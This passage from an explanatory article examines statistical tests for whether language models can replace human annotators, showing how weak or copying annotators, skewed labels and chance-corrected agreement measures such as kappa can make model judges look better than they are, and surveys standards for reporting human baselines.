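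One of the real datasets comes close to this. For WAX, crowd workers read pairs of words such as "shark" and "sharp" and labeled each pair with one of 16 types of relationship. Two workers gave the same label a third of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38 percent of items, yet it passed the test with a winning rate of 0.5. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority 68 percent of the time but beat none of the experts, even with the larger margin. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because MT-Bench has only three categories and fewer items per annotator. Still, anyone who saw only the test results would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o's labels were closer to people's on WAX than on MT-Bench.

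A dominant category can also produce ties when the annotators are good. Experts gave 89 percent of the summaries in SummEval a 5 for consistency, so a model that always answered 5 would tie on at least 89 percent of items and pass. Mistral 7B, a small model, did something similar: it had the highest average advantage probability on SummEval of the six models tested, although its ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items from rare categories. When there are many categories and the annotators are noisy, they suggest using a smaller margin and also reporting accuracy against the majority vote, which would have been revealing in the WAX case.

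### When an expert or an answer key sets the standard

One version of the alt-test uses a single trusted expert's labels in place of the remaining annotators' labels. When an answer key replaces the expert, Calderon and colleagues set the margin to zero.

This version is easy to interpret. The annotator does better when she is right and the model is wrong, and the model does better when the reverse is true. Items that both get right or both get wrong are ties. It follows that

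d̄ = (annotator's accuracy) − (model's accuracy)

so the test is an ordinary comparison of two accuracies, repeated for each person.

Take three careless annotators at 62.5 percent and the model at 77.5 percent. The difference is −0.15. If errors are independent, the annotator alone is right on 14.1 percent of items and the model alone on 29.1 percent. That gives

s = √(0.141 + 0.291 − 0.15²) ≈ 0.64

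and, with 100 items and no margin,

t = −0.15 / (0.64 / √100) ≈ −2.35

The p-value is about 0.01, below the limit of 0.027 that applies when all three results are similar, so the model should beat every annotator. Because samples vary, however, it passes the test only about 60% of the time, by a normal approximation.

Against three careful annotators at 92.5 percent, d̄ is +0.15 and the expected t is about +3.0. Adding items would not help the model pass the test, because the expected t would move further from the threshold for passing.

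Counting wins gives some protection against a single bad annotator. In the exam example, the model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats only the person who scored 20, so its winning rate is 0.33 and it fails the test. Comparing averages is less sensible, because the model would beat the human average of 60.

The test stops protecting against weak annotators once most of the panel is weak. Suppose the three people score 50, 50 and 95 on a 100-question exam, and the model scores 70. The model passes because it comfortably beats two of them, although the third scores 25 points higher than it does. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that weights annotators by quality, for example by their results on a qualification test. If the weights here were the exam scores, the winning rate would be 100/195, or 0.51, and the model would still narrowly pass.

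### Smaller margins and more items

When agreement is low, Calderon and colleagues tell researchers to use a small margin and label more items. They say in one place that the margin should be below 0.1 and in another that it should be at most 0.1. Because 0.1 is their usual value for crowd workers, a study using crowd workers could meet the looser limit without changing its margin.

Shrinking the margin helps. In the table above, a model with 77.5 percent accuracy passes against careless annotators at a margin of 0.1 and fails at zero. But it fails partly because there are only 100 items. With 200, the expected t at zero margin is about −2.2, and the model should pass. The version with an answer key has no margin to shrink, and doubling the items raises the model's chance of passing from about 60 percent to more than 90 percent.

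In each of these wins, the model really is more accurate than the careless annotators, so the result is not a statistical error, and a larger sample makes the difference clearer. More items guard against chance results, but with a weak baseline the measured lead is real and is over the wrong people. A researcher who followed the advice would get a smaller p-value for the same uninformative comparison.

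With a positive margin, extra items can even help a random model pass. With four categories and a margin of 0.1, the random model fails with 100 items, but its expected t reaches −2.1 with 200. With 16 categories, halving the margin to 0.05 makes the model fail with 100 items but not with 400. The two parts of the advice conflict here, and only a margin of zero keeps a random model from replacing random annotators as the sample grows.

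The WAX results fit this pattern. When Calderon and colleagues repeatedly sampled three of the crowd workers and 100 items, GPT-4o's winning rate averaged 0.17. On the full dataset, where each worker had labelled 172 items on average, it was 0.5. The full dataset also had eight workers rather than three, so the number of items may not explain the whole difference.

### One weak annotator on a panel of three

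*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) studied how language models answer questions with false assumptions, such as what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. It used the alt-test to justify having a model, Gemini 3 Flash, score the answers. For the test, three graduate students in language technology scored answers to 74 ordinary questions and 72 with false assumptions. The margin was 0.15, the recommended value for skilled annotators.

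The published advantage probabilities are enough to recalculate the test with no margin, as in the last column.

| Questions | Student | Student at least as good | Model at least as good | t with no margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.851 | 0.932 | −1.5 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.838 | 0.892 | −0.9 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0 |
| False assumption | 1 | 0.833 | 0.861 | −0.4 |
| False assumption | 2 | 0.403 | 0.917 | −6.7 |
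| False assumption | 3 | 0.833 | 0.917 | −1.4 |

With the margin, the model won all six comparisons, and Wang and colleagues write that it "was able to outperform humans" in all cases. This claim is too strong, because the third student tied exactly with the model on ordinary questions, which counts as a win only because of the margin. Without the margin, the model would have beaten one student on one kind of question and failed both tests.

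The second student differs from the other two only on questions with false assumptions. On ordinary questions they did about as well as the others, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. They may have read the scoring scale differently. Their scores also made up half of the standard for judging the other two students, so one unusual annotator affected all three comparisons. The appendix gives no agreement figure for the panel.

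Wang and colleagues needed the test only to justify using the model as a judge, and none of this undermines that decision. But the example shows how easily a writer can go, within a single paragraph, from reporting that a model passed the test to claiming that it is better than the annotators.

### Swapping one label in a panel

The alt-test requires the same few people to label many of the same items, which often doesn't happen in crowdsourced projects. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues, including Calderon, Reichart and Dror, published AltRA-Test to remove this requirement. Eleven of their 20 datasets did not meet the conditions of the earlier tests.

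AltRA-Test measures what happens to agreement when a model joins the panel. The researcher draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and takes three human labels for each. She computes Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and computes alpha again. Then she repeats the draw several hundred times. If R_h is the alpha of the human panel and R_m that of the mixed panel, the model passes when

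R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > 0

in at least 95 percent of the draws. The last term is the margin. The constant of 0.1 means that replacing a label may increase disagreement by up to a tenth, and researchers can choose another value. For larger panels the margin shrinks in proportion, since one label out of ten matters less than one out of three.

The two groups from the noise examples show that the test result depends on the human baseline. In the careful group, alpha is 0.81, and adding the model with 77.5 percent accuracy lowers it to 0.69. This drop exceeds the allowed margin of 0.019, so the model fails. In the careless group, alpha is 0.25, and adding the same model raises it to 0.32, so the model passes even without the margin.

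The margin also grows as agreement falls, from 0.02 at an alpha of 0.8 to 0.08 at 0.2. Omar and colleagues chose this to suit subjective tasks, where some disagreement is normal. But a low alpha can result from either a subjective task or careless annotators, so careless annotators also give the model a wider margin. The alt-test's guidance, which is older, is to use smaller margins when agreement is low, and this guards better against weak baselines.

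### Random labels and the floor of 0.2

If the margin keeps growing, at some point a model that knows nothing will pass. Suppose a model ignores the items and draws labels at random, using each label as often as the annotators do. Three labels make three pairs. After the swap, one pair still consists of two people, with their usual agreement, and the other two pairs agree only by chance. The overall label frequencies haven't changed, so alpha is the average over the three pairs:

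R_m = (R_h + 0 + 0) / 3 = R_h / 3

The swap therefore costs two thirds of R_h, and the model satisfies the condition if

0.1 × (1 − R_h) > (2/3) × R_h

which works out to R_h < 0.1/0.767, or about 0.13. With an unlimited number of items, a random model passes whenever human agreement is below that value.

In a finite sample, a model has to meet the threshold in 95 percent of the draws, which is harder. In the simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random model never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6 to 12 percent of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62 to 92 percent when agreement was below 0.05. These figures agree with the derivation, because between 0.1 and 0.13 the random model is so close to the limit that it would need a very large sample to pass. A model that always gave the most common label passed in at most 32 percent of runs,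 and only when human agreement was near zero.

They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which is somewhat above both 0.1 and 0.13. This minimum excludes random labels, but the noise model shows that it doesn't exclude labels that are better than random but still bad. The next table gives the accuracy that a model must exceed to pass with unlimited items, again with four equally common labels.

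| Agreement among annotators | Annotators' accuracy | Accuracy the model must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| 0.49 | 77.5% | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 45.6% |
| 0.20 | 58.5% | 38.4% |
| 0.13 | 52.1% | 25% (random labels) |

The test permits a model to fall about 2 points short of careful annotators and 20 points short of those at the floor. So a model can be much worse than weak annotators and still count as an adequate replacement. In practice, a model would need to be somewhat better than the table shows to pass, because results from a finite sample are uncertain.

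The simulations behind the default constant were unlikely to reveal this. Omar and colleagues gave both the people and the model noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5, then counted how often noisier and less noisy models passed. With 200 items, models less noisy than the people passed 98 percent of the time, and noisier ones about 1 percent. These figures are better than those of the two earlier tests. But the range ended at 0.5, so annotators at that level were never compared with a noisier model. The closest case had annotators at 0.4 and a model at 0.5, and the model passed in 8 percent of runs. By the formula above, that model is within the margin, so with enough items it would pass almost every time.

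AltRA-Test does better than the alt-test when annotators share a mistake that the model doesn't make. In one simulation, annotators who erred chose the same wrong label half the time. Models noisier than the annotators passed the alt-test, at a margin of 0.1, in 18 percent of runs and AltRA-Test in 2 percent. Comparing a model with one person at a time seems riskier when the whole group shares a misunderstanding.

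### Twenty datasets

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 20 datasets of texts, images, audio and video, with human agreement ranging from 0.01 to 0.90. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings with the default prompting method, and in 95 with each model's best method. In 49 of the 71 passes with the default method, the model raised agreement, which is consistent with it being a better annotator than a typical member of the pool. In four other pairings, agreement didn't fall, but the model failed because the estimate was too uncertain.

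The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on CEBaB, the restaurant reviews, where human agreement was 0.72. None passed on the loneliness dataset, where three annotators rated the intensity of loneliness in texts and their agreement was 0.90. The best mixed panel there reached 0.69. Every model also failed on a set of arguments rated for persuasiveness, where human agreement was 0.31, so low agreement didn't guarantee a pass.

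In four of the five datasets that record which of two outputs people preferred, agreement was close to zero. It was 0.12 for generated images and for web page designs, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic voices. Agreement was 0.28 in the fifth, which compares chatbot replies, and 0.05 in SOMOS, a set of 1-to-5 ratings of synthetic speech. All of these values except the chatbot one are below 0.13, the level at which random labels satisfy the condition in the limit. On SOMOS all seven audio models passed, and six also passed the alt-test. These passes are very weak evidence about the models, and may be weak evidence about the annotators too, since preferences can differ without anyone being careless. Omar and colleagues report these results for completeness and advise researchers to get better annotations first.

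The photographs in CIFAR-10H have known labels, so they could check the test's verdicts against accuracy. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Nine matched or exceeded the average annotator's accuracy of 94 percent, and eight of those passed the test. None of the other 36 passed. This is encouraging, but the margin is tiny when human agreement is as high as it was on CIFAR-10H (0.88). A similar check with poor annotators would be more informative, because that is where the formula predicts problems.

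The choice of test can also change the result. On the nine datasets where both could be applied, AltRA-Test and the alt-test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. They disagreed most on two datasets with human agreement of 0.20, the recommended minimum. For irony detection, AltRA-Test passed 9 of 11 models and the alt-test passed none. For DICES-350, in which people judged the safety of chatbot conversations, AltRA-Test passed 4 models and the alt-test passed 9. Neither test was consistently more lenient, so a researcher whose annotators agree weakly could often find a test that her model passes by trying both.

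### The Statistical Turing Test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (Jiaman He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third procedure, the Statistical Turing Test, which tests whether a model can replace a person in a group without noticeably changing how much the group agrees. A researcher replaces each annotator with the model in turn, averages the resulting alphas, and compares that average with the alpha of the human group over many random resamples. The model passes if two one-sided tests show that agreement has neither fallen nor risen by more than a margin.

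The margin is the difference in agreement between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items, multiplied by a factor the researcher chooses. The proposal gives several values for this factor without recommending one. Weak annotators can also distort this margin. If one group has an alpha of 0.81 and the other 0.25, a factor of 0.5 gives a margin of 0.28, which would hide a large change.

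A model that is much better than the annotators should fail the Statistical Turing Test, because the test requires that agreement within the group not rise, and such a model raises it. On DICES-350, the only one of the 20 datasets with suitable annotations, Omar and colleagues found that two models passed. A third, Gemma 3 12B, failed the full test but passed when they dropped this requirement. The test therefore cannot be used to show that a model outperforms weak annotators.

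## What an agreement figure shows and hides

Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report inter-annotator agreement with every comparison because a model's win doesn't show whether it beat a careful panel or a careless one. A low figure is a sign that the labels are an unreliable standard, but the cause may be unclear guidelines or a subjective question rather than bad annotators. Kappa can also be low because nearly every item has the same correct label, even if the annotators rarely make mistakes.

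### Telling the causes apart

Further evidence can usually separate these causes:

| Possible cause | What to check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Careless work | Repeat some items, and mix in some with obvious answers | People contradict themselves and miss easy items |
| Poor guidelines | Clarify the rules and have the same people label again | Agreement rises |
| Real subjectivity | Show people their own labels again later | They stand by labels that others reject |
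| Skewed labels | Count how often each pair of labels occurs | Percent agreement is high, but one label is very rare |

A single round of labels mixes all of this together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a remedy from survey research, which is to ask the same person twice. A tired annotator will contradict herself in the second round, while one who lacks medical knowledge will make the same mistake both times.

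They applied this idea to 500 sentence pairs that four people had labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. The four also explained their labels, and two months later they judged the whole pool of labels and explanations without knowing who had written which. Departures from the consensus varied more from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on a log-odds scale) than from person to person (0.30) or from round to round (0.22). Difficult sentences therefore explain more of the disagreement in this dataset than careless people do, and a single kappa could not have shown this.

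If unclear guidelines cause low agreement, agreement should rise once the same annotators have settled what the labels mean. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two medical experts checked the facts in AI-generated conclusions, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled eight more conclusions. Their kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.57 on whether the facts were accurate and from 0.55 to 0.68 on whether the conclusions included the important facts. The new conclusions may have been easier, but Nakamura and colleagues saw an even larger rise when they rewrote their instructions without changing the texts.

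Researchers can also be too quick to blame low agreement on the guidelines. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had a non-expert and a professional annotation team label 90 items from an astronomy project. Their kappa was 0.17, which the paper attributes to the labelling scheme, since both had worked carefully from ordered rules and examples. But two leading language models from different companies gave the same label on 67 of the 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60. Every model also agreed with the professionals slightly more than the non-expert did. Shared habits may explain the agreement between the two models, but the non-expert may also have been a weak annotator, in which case beating a human agreement of 0.17 is very little evidence that a model outperforms annotators.

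If settled differences of opinion caused most disagreement between annotators, people should agree with themselves far more than with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, pick the better reply from each pair. The students' choices matched the preferences implied by their own ratings with a kappa of 0.50. The kappa between different students was 0.38 or 0.40, depending on the format. The gap is modest, so slips and the change of format probably account for much of the disagreement.

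Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the pairs people disagreed on most were mostly different in the two formats. They conclude that task design matters more than the individual items. That may be right, but only two people labelled each item, and random mistakes would also fall on different items in each format.

### When nearly every label is the same

For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues had a language model label the steps in AI agents' research, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and the links between them. Three experts then marked each of the model's labels in a sample of 25 research records as correct or wrong. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 92.6 percent of the time, but their kappa was 0.067.

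One pair of experts shows how this happens. The published percentages for their verdicts on steps are enough to reconstruct the table:

| | Expert 2: correct | Expert 2: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1: correct** | 499 | 4 | 503 |
| **Expert 1: wrong** | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| **Total** | 538 | 4 | 542 |

The two experts agree on 499 of the 542 steps, or 92.1 percent. On each of the other 43, one expert flagged the label and the other did not, so they never flagged the same label. If they had given their verdicts at random, at the same rates, they would have agreed on 92.2 percent, because both nearly always say "correct". Kappa is therefore slightly below zero, at −0.014.

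A low kappa of this kind doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Suppose two annotators check restaurant reviews for mentions of food poisoning, and each mislabels a random 5 percent of the reviews. They agree on 90.5 percent whatever the reviews contain, but their kappa is 0.81 if half the reviews mention food poisoning and 0.25 if only 2 percent do. These are also the kappas of the careful and careless groups in the noise model, but here the same two people produce both. Label frequencies made no difference in that model because a guess rarely landed on a rare label, but they matter here because annotators are equally likely to mislabel every review.

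Still, the lower kappa is a good reason to be careful about how the labels are used. When 2 percent of the reviews mention food poisoning, only 28 percent of the reviews that each annotator flags actually mention it. Someone using those flags to find dangerous restaurants would mostly be following up on reviews flagged by mistake.

Statisticians have argued about this since Feinstein and Cicchetti described the problem in 1990. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), the statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every rating as random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items are nearly all alike. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes chance agreement directly, because it always comes from an assumption about how people would label without knowing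 the answer.

Changing the assumption about chance agreement changes the result considerably. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, puts chance agreement low when one label dominates, and it comes to 0.91 for the two experts above. Ríos-García and colleagues report PABAK, an adjusted kappa that sets chance agreement at one half for a yes/no question. It is 0.84 for this pair and 0.853 overall, which they correctly take as confirmation that disagreements are rare. But PABAK is percent agreement on another scale (twice the proportion, minus one), so it can't show whether the experts noticed the same errors.

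*BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, handles the same problem more cautiously. Each of the two raters approved 95 percent of the question-answer pairs. Observed agreement was 0.904, chance agreement was 0.905 and kappa was −0.011. The paper also reports an AC1 of 0.894 but explicitly makes no claim of high chance-corrected agreement. The dataset includes only pairs that both raters approved.

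Skewed labels don't explain every low kappa. In an example from *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), two annotators looked for claims among the 667 sentences of a scientific paper. One marked five sentences, the other marked six, and four were the same. These labels are even more skewed than the experts' verdicts, yet kappa is 0.72 because the annotators mostly found the same rare items. A simple count of the overlap is often more informative than another coefficient. Both annotators marked four of the seven sentences that either one marked, while the two experts had no overlap among the 43 steps that either one flagged.

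Ríos-García and colleagues report that experts agreed with the model 95.7 percent of the time and with each other 92.6 percent of the time, and describe the model's labels as comparable to human ones or slightly better. But an expert agrees with the model whenever she marks its label correct. If two experts each flag 5 labels in 100 as wrong, and never the same ones, each agrees with the model on 95 and with the other expert on 90. Agreement with the model is higher because the experts flagged different labels, and it would be higher whether they were catching real errors or flagging at random.

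### How annotators can agree without being right

Annotators who share a misunderstanding can have a high kappa, as those who trusted misleading headlines did. Annotators can also agree because they copied from the same source, which may be the model under test.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, including 200 about health and COVID-19 vaccination in New York, and chose from a list of themes. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by a language model and could accept or reject them. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of them chose it.

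The researchers then scored the models' original suggestions against both sets of human labels. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones:

| Model | Score against people who worked alone | Score against people who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The two columns differed only in the annotators' labels. Annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, so a health department could have drawn different conclusions from the two sets of labels about why people get vaccinated.

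The two assisted groups were probably adopting some choices peculiar to one model, since GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other at only 0.62. The suggestions may also have helped people label better. Workers who saw them reported understanding the task better, and the unassisted labels were not a gold standard, since agreement in a trial run had been low to medium. Schroeder and colleagues add that experts, or people with a clearer task, might resist suggestions better than crowd workers did.

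Copying also raises agreement among the annotators. The share of GPT-4's suggested themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8 percent when they worked alone to 38 percent when the screen had already highlighted the suggestions. Attention checks would not have revealed the copying, because annotators failed them about equally often with and without the suggestions.

In the extreme case, annotators read none of the restaurant reviews. They accept the model's label on 90 percent of them and label the rest at random, in the usual proportions. Their kappa with one another will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same as the careful group's, and the model's kappa with each of them will be 0.9. Agreement is evidence of quality only if the annotators worked independently of both the model and each other.

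### Misleading ways to report agreement

The most common problem is reporting percent agreement without correcting for chance. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares the failures of two companies' AI systems and finds that they fall into the same category 95.1 percent of the time. Since more than 96 percent of each system's failures belong to one category, kappa is only 0.29. The paper reports both figures and describes kappa as the less misleading one.

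An agreement figure may also describe different annotators from the ones the model was compared with. Gilardi and colleagues reported agreement both for the students who supplied their reference labels and for the crowd workers whom ChatGPT outperformed. If they had given only the students' much higher figure, readers would have known that the reference labels were fairly consistent but not that the human baseline was weak.

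Agreement also looks better on an easier subset, and removing the largest disagreements is bound to raise it. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed ratings that differed by 3 or 4 points, about a tenth of the data, weighted kappa (which penalizes large differences more) rose from 0.48 to 0.70. They take this as a sign that the remaining data is of high quality. But if two people rated replies from 1 to 5 at random, the same filter would raise their weighted kappa from 0 to 0.50, although it would discard about a quarter of the ratings.

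A single agreement figure can hide large differences between fields. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) evaluated their own company's literature-search product and had three biomedical experts check whether answers stated the required facts. Alpha was 0.49 overall but ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology. A model that beat these experts on average might have done so mainly in the fields where they agreed least.

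The immunology figure comes from only 16 items, which shows why agreement figures need confidence intervals. Even with 100 reviews, Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.375 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.56. A model's kappa of 0.45 would be higher than theirs, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Thresholds

Many papers interpret kappa with a scale that the biostatisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff is stricter, and recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. A value of 0.65 is therefore too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard, although Landis and Koch would call it substantial.

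Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. The labels also depend on the choice of coefficient. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged the comments in peer reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two scientists agreed 84.7 percent of the time on whether comments by human reviewers were correct. That agreement was "slight" by kappa (0.12) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.81). Kappa was higher, at 0.34, on whether a comment was significant, even though the paper considers this the most subjective question and the scientists agreed on it only 60.2 percent of the time, so ranking the questions by kappa would wrongly suggest that the judgments of significance were the most reliable.

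Cut-offs also exaggerate small differences. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), two annotators checked 100 possible disputes over whether a paper's ideas were new. The researchers discarded the labels for the type of dispute because kappa was 0.40, but kept the labels for whether the model had identified the right earlier work, where kappa was 0.47. With 100 items, a gap of 0.07 is well within sampling error. However, a third annotator settled the disagreements on the labels they kept.

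Thresholds are more useful if researchers choose them before seeing the results. Dorm and Vesterbacka decided in advance to call their model judge adequate only if the experts' alpha reached 0.80 on whether an answer stated a fact, and 0.667 when the experts also distinguished contradictions from omissions. The experts reached 0.53 and 0.49, so Dorm and Vesterbacka gave no verdict and described the result as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". They did this even though the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, beat all three experts on the alternative annotator test with a margin of 0.2, and its average kappa with an expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between experts.

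This restraint kept them from claiming that the judge was more reliable than a typical expert, which might have been true. If errors were independent, the square-root correction would put the judge's reliability at about 0.85 and a typical expert's at 0.69. The minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend only keeps random labels from passing their test.

### Disagreement as information

Agreement thresholds rest on the assumption that good annotators ought to agree, which Plank (2022) disputes for many language tasks in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from human label variation, in which people give different labels that are all plausible. For example, if someone asks "Everything ok?" and a friend answers "I'm just mad at my agent", annotators can reasonably differ over whether the answer means yes or no. Plank accepts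 that some questions, such as whether a picture contains a bird, have a single right label, but she objects to assuming that all questions do.

On this view, demanding high agreement can do harm. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on all 100 comments, and Chloe marks 10 more of them as offensive because she recognizes insults that the other two have never heard. Average pairwise agreement is 93 percent. A project manager who wants a better figure can replace Chloe, train her to ignore the insults or drop the 10 comments. Each option will raise agreement to 100 percent, but the labels will be worse, and a model that misses the same insults will look perfect. Calderon and colleagues also regard disagreement on inherently subjective tasks as a feature, citing Basile and colleagues (2021), who want evaluations to take it into account.

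People who need one label per item can reasonably reply that a moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, and that a hospital can't act on three diagnoses at once. Plank herself notes that most papers on learning from human disagreement still test their methods against single labels. Some odd labels are also errors rather than valuable minority readings, and if researchers could attribute any low kappa to human variation, they could never call a careless panel weak.

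Plank acknowledges that separating errors from legitimate variation is an unsolved problem. The data that Chew and colleagues used can help because annotators later judged their own labels. By the paper's estimates, a typical annotator disagreed with the consensus about 18 percent of the time but later rejected only about 7 percent of their own labels. This suggests that annotators still considered many of their minority answers correct. But both estimates are very uncertain because they come from only four annotators, who may also have been reluctant to admit mistakes.

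Chew and colleagues suggest choosing the standard according to the pattern of disagreement. If everyone struggles with the same items, it is reasonable to assume that each item has a single correct answer. If particular people consistently side with one another, that assumption probably isn't reasonable, and a majority vote mostly reflects who was on the panel.

The choice affects what it means for a model to outperform annotators. Suppose 60 of 100 readers find a remark offensive and 40 don't. A model that labels it offensive matches the majority vote, and the 40 dissenters count as wrong. If their reading is legitimate, the model's answer is more popular than theirs but no better. Plank favours comparing a model's probabilities with the full spread of human labels as well as with the majority vote. By that measure, a model that gave "offensive" a 60 percent chance would beat one that gave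 it 100 percent, although both would get the same score against the majority vote.

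## What evaluators are asked to disclose about annotators

An agreement figure doesn't show who the annotators were or how they worked. Only the researchers can supply that information, and several reporting standards now list what they should disclose. Most papers report less than half of it. Without a complete and truthful description of the annotators and their work, readers have little chance of noticing when someone uses a weak baseline to support a bad claim, though the description can't prevent this.

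### What a reader needs to know

Suppose the researcher with the restaurant reviews writes only that the model scored 88 and human annotators scored 80. To judge the 80, a reader needs to know about ten things:

| What the study should state | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|
| Number of people | One unusual person sets the baseline |
| Recruitment | The researcher used whoever was at hand |
| Qualifications | The "experts" know a neighbouring subject |
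| Training and practice | People were still learning the labels when scoring began |
| Guidelines | The model's prompt contains rules that people never saw |
| Pay and bonuses | People had little reason to take care |
| Time allowed and time spent | People rushed |
| Tools and equipment | People lacked web search, a dictionary or a decent screen |
| Exclusions and pilots | The researcher dropped good annotators or kept the worse group |
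| Items and scoring on each side | People got harder questions or a stricter scoring rule |

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how people's accuracy on questions about images depends on how they view the images, a detail that hardly any study reports. They recruited 100 people online, showed them images from ten benchmarks, and had them choose between two answers to a question about each. When an image appeared for 80 milliseconds and the question came afterwards, people were right 66.9 percent of the time, and 13 of the 20 models tested did better. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0 percent of the time, and only 6 models did better. Every participant worked under both conditions, so a description of their education, recruitment and pay would be identical for the two baselines.

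An 80-millisecond glimpse is an extreme case. But even with unlimited time, people scored 5 points higher when they saw the question before the image, and a researcher could easily choose the worse order without thinking about it.

Screen size can matter even more. The V\* benchmark requires people to find small details in large images, and its creators reported a human accuracy of 98.95 percent. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6 percent on a sample of its questions in the best of four conditions, and guessing would give 50 percent. The images were at most 6.7 inches wide, and participants could not zoom in. Kang and colleagues advise researchers to label such a score "display-limited", since a model may beat it only because it had access to more of the image's detail.

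### What the standards ask for

Calderon and colleagues give a short list for anyone who reports the results of their test. Researchers should:

1. describe the annotators' profile, expertise, guidelines and training, and the overall process;
2. explain their choice of margin;
3. choose a suitable number of items;
4. report how reliable the annotators were, for example by giving their agreement;
5. name the models they compared and give each one's average advantage probability;
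6. give the winning rate of the model they selected.

Only the first and fourth points describe the human baseline. Pay, time, tools and exclusions are covered, if at all, by "the overall process", so a researcher could follow the list carefully without mentioning that people had 24 seconds per question. The list also omits the model's prompt, which a reader needs to check whether people and the model had the same instructions.

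The most detailed of these standards covers a narrower field. When AI companies release a new model, many publish a model report with the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting such tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. Three of the criteria deal with human baselines:

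| Subject | Half a point | Full point also requires |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Their number and specific qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely source of bias |
| Their scores | Suitable summary statistics | Measures of uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and important differences between the human test and the model's |
| Their working conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated them, how long they took, and any problems |

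The model report itself must include all of this, even if another organisation tested the people and published the details elsewhere. A company with no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

McCaslin and colleagues also wrote sample passages of good reporting. In their invented study, 15 scientists with doctorates earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. They average 62 percent on the whole test, but the microbiologists among them average 71.2 percent on questions about modifying pathogens. The passage gives both averages in one sentence, so readers can see that a model scoring 68 percent on those questions would be above the experts' overall average but below the microbiologists'. It also includes the limitation that few of the 15 had direct experience of weapons development.

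None of the three criteria mentions training or exclusions by name. For more guidance, McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to the recommendations on human baselines by Wei and colleagues (2025), from which they borrow several points. One is that researchers should decide how many people to test with a power calculation, which estimates the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size. Another is that researchers sometimes shorten a test for people to save money, which makes the human scores less comparable with the model's. They also cite Wei and colleagues' complaint that model reports claim scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

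McCaslin and colleagues worry that a poorly run human test will make a model look more dangerous than it is. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to exaggerate its skill at labelling or coding, but not its skill with pathogens. Careful human baselines in the safety chapter of a company's model report are therefore weak evidence that the baselines in its advertising are equally careful.

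### How much researchers disclose

Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline. Of the 49 that had one, 28 left out the number of participants, only one gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues stress that these are gaps in documentation and that the studies themselves may have been careful.

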